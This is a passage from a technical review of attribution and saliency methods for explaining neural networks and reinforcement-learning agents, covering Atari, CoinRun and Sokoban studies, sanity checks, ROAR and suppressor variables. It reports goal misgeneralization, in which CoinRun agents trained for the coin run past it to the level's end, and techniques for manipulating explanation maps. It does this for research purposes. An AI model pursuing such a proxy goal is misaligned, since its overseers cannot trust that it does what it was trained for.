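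The best-known explanation was that Breakout agents learn to aim the ball at a tunnel in the bricks. If so, the tunnel should stay salient wherever it is. Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways and found that saliency on the tunnel weakened when the bricks moved left and grew when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern. A general ability to recognise tunnels can't explain these results. But the saliency map may still have been accurate. The network may have learned to respond to gaps only in certain places, in which case the mistake was in how the map was interpreted.

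In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues changed the display in four ways, such as fixing it at one number or resetting it to zero every few steps. Each change altered how much reward the agent earned, typically because it died early, so the agent relied on the display. Yet saliency on the score stayed much the same whether the agent played nearly as well as before or much worse. For the object-hiding maps, the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27. The maps had found a feature that mattered, but its brightness was a poor guide to the effect of changing it.

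The third explanation was that an Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies, since enemies seemed to light up as they approached. In ordinary play, the blur method gave a weak correlation in the expected direction for all five enemies, from −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, with no consistent direction. Something other than distance that varied during play probably caused the original pattern.

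Atrey and colleagues conclude that heat maps are suitable for exploring an agent's behaviour but not for explaining it. Their experiments show that an explanation can be wrong even when it fits both the heat maps and the agent's play. The experiments covered one type of agent in two games, so they don't show how often such explanations fail in general.

### Following relevance through training

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, try to meet this criticism by measuring the maps and pairing them with tests of behaviour. By "attention" they mean the relevance that falls on an object, not the attention layers of a transformer. They label the objects in 50 fixed frames, apply LRP, and compute a profile

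h(o) = average over frames of Σ_k R_k · S_k(o)

where R_k is the relevance of unit k in the last hidden layer and S_k(o) is the share of that unit's relevance that reaches object o. The sum covers the units that carry 90% of the relevance. Since the frames never change, any change in the profile during training must come from the network's weights.

Researchers trained agents with four algorithms on four Atari games. In Breakout, all the agents first shifted relevance from the bricks and the on-screen score to the ball and paddle, before their scores improved noticeably. By the end of training, agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn to predict the reward each action will bring, had about 60% of their relevance on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with the actor-critic algorithms A2C and PPO.

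These profiles suggest that recolouring the bricks should hurt the first two kinds of agent more, and it did. Their rewards fell almost to nothing at some points in training, whereas A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall, which had little relevance, made no measurable difference to any of the agents. QR-DQN's final score was about 400, similar to those of A2C and PPO, so the score alone would not have revealed this weakness.

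The experiment also addresses part of the objection to the LRP rules, because the colour test doesn't depend on LRP and the result about the bricks also appeared with gradients, SmoothGrad and the blur method. The LRP maps for Atari may still show little of what the later layers do, because Beylier and colleagues used the positive-only rule above the lowest layer.

The researchers tested the effect of rewards in a modified version of Pong with a second ball. Some agents earned points for hitting this ball, and others earned nothing. In trials where an agent could reach only one ball, it most often went for the one with more relevance, even after the researchers swapped the balls' colours. Agents that had never earned anything from the second ball still gave it some relevance and sometimes went for it.

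The evidence is weaker in the paper's simulation of a human arm pressing buttons. According to the maps, agents trained with fixed buttons relied heavily on the arm's sense of its own position, while agents trained with buttons that moved relied more on the buttons. Beylier and colleagues interpret the reliance on arm position as possible overfitting. Moving the buttons for agents trained with fixed ones would have tested this directly. Someone must also choose the objects beforehand, so the method can miss a policy that relies on a distance or a speed.

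### From objects on the screen to features in the network

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) attributed an agent's decisions to internal features instead of regions of the screen. Their agent played CoinRun, a game with randomly generated levels in which a figure runs and jumps past enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end. The agent is rewarded only for getting the coin, so the value function's output is roughly the probability that the agent will complete the level.

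The researchers applied Integrated Gradients to the third of five convolutional layers instead of to the pixels, with zero activity as the baseline. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation to reduce the layer's 32 channels to a few features, most of them close to a single channel. To label a feature, they looked at the parts of game screens that activated it most. Feature visualisation didn't help because it produced only clouds of colour beyond the first layer. They suspect the network recognised objects by small configurations of pixels, which works on game screens but makes the network respond unpredictably to other images.

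The trained agent failed about one level in 200, and Hilton and colleagues could usually work out why. In one case, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent had no memory, so it drifted too far right and hit the buzzsaw. The features also explained sudden errors in the value. The value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step when a curved yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin feature, and fell from 94% to 85% when the agent's own crouching figure activated the buzzsaw feature.

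These explanations came after the event. For a test that could fail, the researchers edited the network to remove one feature. If v is the feature's direction in the layer's activity, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

P = I − v·vᵀ / ‖v‖²

which deletes the part of the activity that lies along v and leaves the rest alone. If the labels are right, the edited agent should fail because of the removed object and otherwise play as before. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 levels that each version failed, by cause:

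| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The failures rose where the labels predicted. Collisions with enemies moving right rose less, possibly because enemies can change direction. Removing the buzzsaw feature caused only about 39% as many extra buzzsaw failures as making the buzzsaws invisible (last row), so the network had other ways to detect them. Repeating the edit raised this to around 50% at most before other abilities suffered. The network used the feature, but a description of the agent that included only this feature would have been incomplete.

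Hilton and colleagues could find such features only because the agent had trained on many levels. They trained further agents on fewer levels and had two researchers judge whether each feature made sense. These are averages over two agents, and over both researchers for the last column:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
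| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

Every agent completed over 99% of the levels it had trained on. But the agent trained on only 100 levels seemed to estimate value by memorising how many steps were left, and its features picked out irrelevant background objects. The researchers propose that interpretable features tend to arise if, and only if, the training examples vary enough at the relevant level of abstraction. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but not their appearance or the rules of the game, and the researchers found clear features only in the layer that detected objects.

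They call this hypothesis "highly unproven". The judgements were subjective, and for one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher found 52.5% of the features interpretable while the other researcher found 8.75% interpretable. The researchers could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. If the hypothesis is right, features are hardest to interpret in agents that have memorised their training, which are also the agents most likely to fail in new situations.

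### Seeing the coin and pursuing something else

Every CoinRun level ends with both a coin and a long wall. Hilton and colleagues point out that this makes the attributions ambiguous, even when an agent seems to pursue the coin. If the value should rise by 2 points near the end of a level, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same value as long as the coin and the wall appear together.

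In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, then put it in random places. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The team found that the agent published by Hilton and colleagues also ran past moved coins, even though its coin feature had raised the value estimate on ordinary levels.

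Langosco and colleagues tested what the critic had learned by comparing its output on 950 images with and without a coin. The value it assigned was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Gradient maps of the value highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. Anyone relying on those maps might have concluded that the agent was heading for the wall.

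When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there, even though the value was highest just before the wall. The critic had learned to assign high value to the wall and the policy had learned to move right, although the reward had always been for the coin. Correctly explaining the value would therefore have given the wrong explanation for the agent's actions.

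In another experiment, agents learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, they chose the gem 89% of the time. No one could have predicted this from a heat map highlighting the original line.

It isn't clear how well CoinRun agents represent the coin. Trinh and Nguyen report evidence that their agent's internal state did not represent the coin in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), whereas Hilton and colleagues had found a feature that responded to coins. Differences in training may explain this. More varied training levels did change what agents pursued. Langosco and colleagues got much better results after placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they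 were.

### A plan that is not on the screen

In Sokoban, a puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can make the puzzle unsolvable with one wrong push. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that played Sokoban well without being given a model of the rules or a search procedure. They asked whether it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. They did not use heat maps, citing Atrey and colleagues' criticism that the results depend on subjective interpretation.

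The agent's network has a memory laid out as an 8 by 8 grid, like the board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers. It updates this memory three times before every move. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict two things about each square from its 32 numbers:

- the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, or "never"
- the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square, or "never"

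The probes did far better than similar probes that saw only the board, so it is unlikely that they had learned to solve the puzzle themselves. The predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time. In some examples, the agent first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra updates, the predictions became steadily more accurate.

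To find out whether the agent used these routes, Bush and colleagues changed the plan and watched what it did. They built levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. To the 32 numbers g of a square, they added the probe's own vector w for the prediction they wanted:

g ← g + w

They added "never" to squares on the short route and a direction to the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar size. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each type:

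| Layer changed | Agent's own route: probe vectors | Agent's own route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors sometimes worked, and their success varied widely, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the short route in any way. But the probe vectors worked much more often in every layer. The starting board was the same with and without the intervention, so it can't explain why the agent took a different route.

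Bush and colleagues found further evidence by testing the agent after every million steps of training for the first 50 million. The better the probes could read the agent's plans, the more extra puzzles it solved when it had time to stand still before moving.

The interventions are strong evidence that the agent acts on these internal routes. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it comes mainly from selected examples in which the agent replaced a bad route with a better one. An agent could also improve a route using learned rules of thumb, without predicting what each push would lead to. Sokoban suits this method unusually well because the network's memory has the same layout as the board and the researchers could guess which concepts a plan would need. They also found signs of planning in a network of a different design and in a small version of Pac-Man, but it is still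 unknown whether ordinary agents learn to plan in less orderly environments.

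## Experiments on whether the recovered features are the ones used

Bush and colleagues could check their account of the Sokoban agent by rewriting its plan and watching where it went. Most heat maps have no such check. Nobody knows in advance which pixels a network relies on, and Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that heat maps would be unnecessary if this were known.

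People tend to judge a saliency map by whether it highlights what they would have looked at themselves. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed the weakness of this test using an edge detector, a standard program that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no network or training data, yet its pictures looked strikingly like some saliency maps and often covered the parts of the image that seemed relevant to the label. Someone who takes the outline of a bird as the reason for the label "bird" may only be confirming what they expected.

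### Scrambling the weights and the labels

A map that explains a trained network should change when someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the first test, they replaced the weights with random numbers in stages, from the output down, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They did this to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 stages, and to smaller networks that classified handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. In the second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it got over 95% of the shuffled examples right. Such a network can only memorise the labels, and it does no better than chance on new images.

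They measured similarity partly by rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, stayed the same no matter how many layers had random weights. Shuffling the labels changed the guided backpropagation maps, but they still highlighted most of the digit. This fits the proof by Nie and colleagues that guided backpropagation largely copies the input image.

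Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. A bird was still recognisable in their maps after several stages of scrambling. The rank correlation stayed high when the researchers ignored the signs of the values, but fell to about zero almost immediately when they included them. Multiplying by the input explains the difference. Black pixels have the value 0 and get no contribution, so a digit on a black background keeps its shape in the map even if the gradient is pure noise. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) confirmed this effect in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, but found that conclusions about images don't carry over directly to text.

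The plain gradient can also trace outlines in an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues showed this with a network that applies one random filter across the image, passes the results through a ReLU and adds them up. The gradient at each pixel depends on which units around it are active, and this pattern is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge.

A method that fails the scrambling test is unsuitable for debugging, since a map that looks the same for a random network can't reveal a fault in the trained one. Passing the test shows only that the map depends on the weights somehow, and a random pattern generated from the weights would also pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that the rank correlation between a vision transformer's maps before and after scrambling was low, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but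 the low correlation doesn't establish that.

Some methods can also pass the sanity checks after a small modification. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) made gradient times input and LRP pass by comparing the maps of all the labels instead of using only the chosen label's map.

### Objections to the scrambling test

A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a trained network and an untrained one may both respond mainly to the digit. Similar maps for the two networks would then not be evidence against the mapping method. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) therefore designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image combined an object that determined the label, such as an espresso, with an irrelevant object, such as a baboon. Gradient and guided backpropagation maps highlighted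 only the espresso for a network trained on this task, but highlighted both objects for the untrained network.

Guided backpropagation therefore passes the test on some tasks. The evidence is example images rather than measurements, and it is compatible with the copying explanation. Training may have made the convolutional layers filter out baboons, in which case a copy of whatever passes through them would leave the baboon out.

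In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues object to using the test to rank methods. SSIM, a common similarity measure, is close to zero for two unrelated noise patterns. The test counts low similarity as a good result, so maps of pure noise get nearly the best possible score, and noisy gradients have an unfair advantage.

Their second objection is that scrambling from the top leaves the lower layers intact at first. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, whether its weights are trained or random, so a correct map should leave the lake blank in both cases. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of one such network, ResNet-34, its class scores still correlated with the original ones, so the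 maps should remain similar too.

They compared the scrambling results with a test that replaces image patches with blurred copies, in order of relevance, and tracks the class score. In this test, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, although guided backpropagation had done worse than all three under scrambling.

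These objections are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. But a map that stays the same after every layer has been randomized is still a problem, because no trained layer is left to explain the similarity. Binder and colleagues themselves accept that a good map should depend on the weights.

*Playing the Network Backward* shows where that dependence can get lost. Suppose a second network computes ReLU(2.5·x1 + x2). At (2, 1) it outputs 6, like the small network, and LRP's positive-only rule gives both networks the map (5, 1). But the relevance takes different routes:

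| Route | Small network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| through h1 to x1 | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| through h1 to x2 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| through h2 to x1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The paper compares such distributions with the Hellinger distance

H = √(1 − Σ √(p·q))

where p and q are the probabilities of the same route in the two networks. H is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no route in common. Here it is about 0.55, even though the maps are the same.

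In the paper's tests on real networks, which were randomised from the top layer down, this distance rose at the first randomised layer and levelled off near the value for completely random networks. Yet on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the alpha-beta rule's map of the fully random network still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original map, the highest of any method tested. The backward computation depends on the learned weights, but much of that dependence can disappear when the method adds up all the routes that end at the same pixel. The paper acknowledges that this finding doesn't fix the heat map, which is what people look at.

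### Deleting pixels and retraining

A deletion test removes the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how far the class score falls. It tests the network itself, but a photograph full of grey holes is unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. The result also depends on what replaces the deleted values. At (2, 1) in the small network, for example, x2 seems irrelevant if we replace it with 0 but not if we replace it with 5.

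Hooker and colleagues measured how much the unfamiliarity matters by removing 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs at random. The accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on such photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for the labels was still there. They therefore built retraining into their test, ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. Train a network and compute a heat map for every training and test image.
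2. In each image, replace a chosen percentage of the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

A lower accuracy means that the map identified pixels the new network needed. Hooker and colleagues checked the procedure on artificial data with four informative features and 12 useless ones, using the worst possible ranking, which puts the useless features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed high until they began removing informative features.

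The table shows accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels from photographs of birds (Birdsnap) and meals (Food-101):

| Pixels removed according to | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing removed | 66.65% | 84.54% |
| random choice | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| edge detector | 44.33% | 69.58% |
| gradient | 56.08% | 78.36% |
| guided backpropagation | 59.76% | 75.69% |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.30% | 80.87% |
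| SmoothGrad | 65.02% | 83.14% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40% | 8.34% |
| VarGrad | 9.23% | 15.69% |

Removing pixels at random did more damage than removing the pixels ranked highest by the gradient, Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation. Removing those ranked highest by SmoothGrad, which makes gradient maps look better, did even less damage. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, picked out pixels whose removal did far more.

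The methods did poorly partly because the ranking put strongly negative values last, although these may matter as much as positive ones. When Hooker and colleagues squared the values from the three basic methods before ranking them, the methods did slightly better than random choice.

The shape of the deleted area also matters. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, deleted half of each bird photograph in another dataset without using any heat map. After retraining, accuracy was 70.99% when they deleted scattered pixels and 28.15% when they deleted a single rectangle. Deleting scattered pixels removes less information because neighbouring pixels look much the same.

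A method can therefore improve its ROAR score just by producing blurrier maps. Blurring a finished map uses neither the network nor the photograph, so it can't add information about the network. Yet it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later version of the test intended to remove such distortions. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that its method's maps matched Grad-CAM's ROAR results once they were smoothed. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects, so some of these two methods' lead may come from the same effect.

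Song and colleagues also prove that a map with no information about the network can score better than an accurate one. In their example, an image has two pixels and the label equals the first. An accurate method points to whichever pixel the network uses. Maps that always point to the first pixel reveal nothing about the network, but they score better because deleting the pixel they point to always removes the label.

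ROAR measures how well a new network can classify images without the deleted pixels, which may not show whether the original network relied on them. For the classifier that recognised horses by a source tag, a correct map would highlight the tag. After the tag is removed, a new classifier could learn to recognise horses from their shape, and the small drop in accuracy would count against the map even though it was correct.

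### Images with a planted answer

Another way to test a method is to construct the data so that the right answer is known. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) does this with BlockMNIST. Each image consists of two blocks, stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both labels. The trained networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the square pattern almost never changed a prediction.

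The gradient maps still highlighted both blocks. When the researchers always put the digit on top, the maps highlighted only the digit. They call the highlighting of both blocks feature leakage, because the map of one image also shows places where useful features occur in other images. They prove that it happens for a simplified version of the data and a very wide network with one hidden layer, where the gradient can be equally large at every position where the signal ever appears and zero everywhere else.

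The gradient is a valid measure of sensitivity, but the pixels with the largest gradients did not necessarily do the most to determine this prediction. A network that must recognise a digit in either place may be sensitive to small changes in both.

On ordinary images, Shah and colleagues used a variant of ROAR:

DiffROAR = accuracy with only the top k% of pixels − accuracy with only the bottom k%

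They retrained a network to measure each of the two accuracies. A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means the pixels ranked lowest were more useful than those ranked highest for predicting the label. Gradient maps scored above zero for a simple network that read house numbers. But on photographs from CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the gradient maps of standard ResNets scored below zero whenever k was under 40%.

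Networks trained to resist adversarial changes did much better. Their gradient maps scored above zero on the ordinary datasets and highlighted only the digit in BlockMNIST. But this approach requires training a different network, so it can't explain a decision an ordinary network has already made.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Heat maps would be most useful for finding a shortcut that the investigator has not thought of. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added three kinds of shortcut to X-rays of hands and knees and to photographs of dogs. The shortcuts were a hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background, and each occurred with only one class.

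To confirm that a network relied on a shortcut, the researchers added the shortcut to images that the network had not assigned to the associated class and measured how often it switched to that class. They required a rate above 85% for a shortcut network and below 10% for a normal one. They then compared the maps that gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation produced for the two kinds of network.

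When the researchers knew which shortcut to look for and used images containing it, the maps could reveal the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. The maps could also highlight a shortcut that the network ignored. On images without a shortcut, which might be all an unsuspecting investigator has, the maps did not reliably distinguish a network that used a shortcut from a normal one. In a study with 200 people, no method helped participants who had received no warning about possible shortcuts.

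This need not conflict with Lapuschkin and colleagues' discovery of the source tags, which nobody had suspected. Many of their horse pictures contained tags, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. Computing maps for a whole class and grouping them, as they did, makes such a find more likely, provided that the shortcut is visible and occurs in the collection.

According to Adebayo and colleagues, Bastings and colleagues ran a similar experiment on text in 2021 and found that success depended on the task and the shortcut. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts after all, and proposes a measure for comparing explanations of every type.

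### Changing the map without changing the decision

A heat map can also change when the network's decision does not. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), Ghorbani and colleagues searched for changes to an image that would alter its heat map but not its label. They found imperceptible changes that worked on maps from gradients, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, according to *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019). The highlighted areas moved to parts of the image that people would not consider relevant.

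The small network has the same weakness, since its gradient jumps from (3, 0) to (1, 1) when h2 switches off between the inputs (1, 1.9) and (1, 2.1). An image classifier has a vast number of these switching points. An attack on the map can move the image along the boundary between two classes, without having to cross it as an attack on the label must.

Both gradients in the example are correct, but an explanation of one image may not hold for another that looks identical. Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude from this that heat maps are meaningless, just as attacks on labels don't make networks useless.

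Sarpong and Commey report that manipulation can produce arbitrary maps with a negligible effect on the prediction. Dombrowski and colleagues demonstrated this in 2019 by moving the image, and later proposed a defence that *Playing the Network Backward* also derives from its games. The defence replaces ReLU with a smooth approximation, Softplus:

Softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^z)

With Softplus in the small network, the gradient hardly changes across the line, going from about (2.00, 0.42) at (1, 1.9) to (1.91, 0.48) at (1, 2.1). Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that replacing ReLU and max-pooling with smoother functions also made explanations more reliable, as measured by infidelity. However, if the smoother functions are used only to compute the map, the map explains a smoothed version of the network, as with SmoothGrad.

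*Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti, 2021) found that explanation maps could change greatly even when an adversarial attack failed to change the label. Maps from Bayesian networks, which use a probability distribution over weights instead of a single set, were considerably more stable.

Kindermans and colleagues devised a test in which the network's behaviour doesn't change at all. They added the same constant to every input and adjusted the first layer's biases to cancel it. For example, we can add 1 to every x1 in the small network and change the hidden units to

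h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1),  h2 = ReLU(2·x1 − x2 − 2)

The old input (2, 1) becomes (3, 1), but the hidden values, the output and the gradient, (3, 0), stay the same. Guided backpropagation also passes, because it uses only the weights and the pattern of active units. But gradient times input changes from (6, 0) to (9, 0), and Integrated Gradients with the baseline (0, 0) changes from (6, 0) to (5.85, 0.15).

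If we shift the baseline to (1, 0) along with the data, Integrated Gradients gives (6, 0) again. For this method, the test mainly shows that the meaning of a zero baseline depends on how the data is encoded.

### Why the rankings disagree

The same method can do well in one test and badly in another:

| Method | Scrambling the weights | Blurring patches | ROAR | Constant shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
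| gradient | map changes | weak | worse than random | no change |
| Integrated Gradients | signs change, outline stays | weak | worse than random | changes unless the baseline shifts too |
| guided backpropagation | map stays the same | strong | worse than random | no change |

Scrambling the weights tests whether the map depends on them, while blurring patches tests whether the network's score depends on the highlighted area. A picture of an object's outline could do well on the blurring test, because hiding the object usually lowers the score, but badly on the scrambling test. ROAR gives better scores to maps that highlight information a new network can't find elsewhere in the image. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports good results on both scrambling and ROAR for maps from a trained masking model. Good results on both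 are better evidence than either alone, but they don't show that the original network used the masked pixels.

Recent benchmarks of vision transformers disagree as well. *Playing the Network Backward* compared methods on ViT-B/16 using 565 photographs, with a subset of 200 for the noise test. In addition to the tests of localisation and pixel removal described earlier, it used these four measures:

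| Method | Brightest point on object (higher is better) | Top pixels on object (higher is better) | Selectivity, a deletion score (lower is better) | Largest change under noise (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gradient | 0.361 | 0.386 | 6.033 | 1.290 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.706 | 0.675 | 5.029 | 0.597 |
| LRP with extra weight on positive contributions | 0.873 | 0.816 | 4.451 | 0.300 |
| AttnLRP | 0.855 | 0.809 | 4.582 | 0.456 |
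| KernelSHAP | 0.961 | 0.823 | 5.140 | 0.897 |
| alpha-beta LRP | 0.724 | 0.699 | 4.854 | 0.166 |
| game variant, averaged over 50 altered copies | 0.855 | 0.836 | 5.010 | 0.441 |

A different method scores best in each column. KernelSHAP, which estimates contributions by hiding groups of pixels, leads the first column partly because it gives every pixel in a group the same value, and the measure counts a success if any pixel in the brightest group lies on the object. When one pixel was instead drawn at random from that group, KernelSHAP scored lower than the game variant.

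Alpha-beta LRP's map changed least both when the researchers added noise to the image and when they scrambled the network's weights. Stability under noise is desirable, but a map can also be stable because it is insensitive to the network. The best method differed between the two deletion measures, with AttnLRP doing best when the researchers removed the most relevant pixels one after another. AttnLRP led in pixel removal on ViT-B/16, but simpler LRP rules did better on VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

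The language model results of You and colleagues follow the same pattern, since CP-LRP and AttnLRP each came out ahead in one of the two tests on short film reviews. The choice of method matters because different methods often explain the same prediction differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

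## Mathematical limits on what attribution can tell

Better benchmarks would not remove all of this disagreement, because several theorems limit what a list of scores for input features can reveal about a model. Small examples are enough to show why these theorems hold.

### Relied upon but uninformative

Suppose that a sensor on the scalp picks up a brain signal s together with unrelated noise n, such as the heartbeat, and that a second sensor picks up only the noise:

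x1 = s + n,  x2 = n

If x1 = s + n and x2 = n, the model x1 − x2 recovers the signal s exactly. For s = 3 and n = 5, the inputs are 8 and 5 and the output is 3. The gradient is (1, −1), so gradient times input gives (8, −5). The second input gets a large score, although x2 alone contains no information about s.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, used this example to warn researchers against treating a classifier's weights as a map of brain function. A surgeon who relied on such a map might cut in the wrong place. In another of their examples, two experimental conditions differ in the average of x1 but not of x2, and the noise in the two inputs is correlated. The best linear classifier gives x2, which is uninformative on its own, twice the weight of x1. The classifier's output has a correlation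 of 0.92 with the condition, compared with 0.83 for x1 alone and 0.04 for x2 alone.

An input that improves a prediction only by removing noise from another input is a suppressor variable. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, showed that explanation methods for neural networks inherit the problem, since a linear model is the simplest neural network. For the sensor model, the gradient, deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation all return the weights, (1, −1). The basic LRP rule returns gradient times input, which is the sum of a signal part and a noise part:

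(8, −5) = (3, 0) + (5, −5)

The two noise terms cancel when the model adds up its inputs. A heat map shows them separately, so they stay visible.

The remedy is to learn from the data how the inputs vary with the output. Haufe and colleagues proved that, for a linear model with one output, the covariance of each input with that output gives the direction in which the signal changes the inputs. In the sensor example, x1 varies with s and x2 does not, so the direction is (1, 0) and the corrected attribution is (3, 0). Kindermans and colleagues extended this to deep networks by estimating a direction for every unit. In VGG-16, the learned directions captured more information about the units' outputs than the weights did. Integrated Gradients would also give (3, 0) from the baseline (5, 5), which has the same noise and no signal, but choosing that baseline requires knowing the noise.

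*cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that looking at one input at a time can miss information that inputs provide only in combination. If the right answer is "yes" whenever exactly one of two coins shows heads, neither coin has any covariance with the answer, but the two together determine it. In the sensor example, too, x2 becomes informative once we know x1. If we know that x1 is 8 and then learn that x2 is 5, we can conclude that s is 3.

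The score of −5 correctly describes the model's arithmetic. If we hold x1 at 8 and raise x2 from 5 to 6, the output falls from 3 to 2, so the model does rely on x2. But the score is misleading as evidence that x2 has something to do with the signal. If the heartbeat itself gets stronger and n rises from 5 to 6, both inputs rise by 1 and the output stays at 3.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) argues that people usually do take it that way. The paper proposes a minimum requirement, the statistical association property: a feature may get a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the prediction target. Gradients, LRP and Integrated Gradients all violate this requirement. Deletion tests do not expose the violation, because removing x2 leaves the model with only s + n, so its accuracy falls and x2 appears important.

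A hiring model may give weight to an applicant's sex because it discriminates, or because it is removing the influence of sex from another input, and the weight alone does not show which. *Feature salience* (2026) similarly argues that a classifier may use a watermark only to remove unwanted variation, in which case trying to correct the classifier could make it less accurate for no benefit.

But for some purposes an engineer needs to see a high score for x2. If the second sensor fails and reads 0, the output jumps from 3 to 8, and an engineer relying on a map that left x2 blank would have had no warning. The two interpretations agree if the inputs are uncorrelated, but pixels and brain recordings are usually correlated.

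### Adding the same function to every score

An image classifier usually turns its class scores f_i into probabilities with a softmax:

p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

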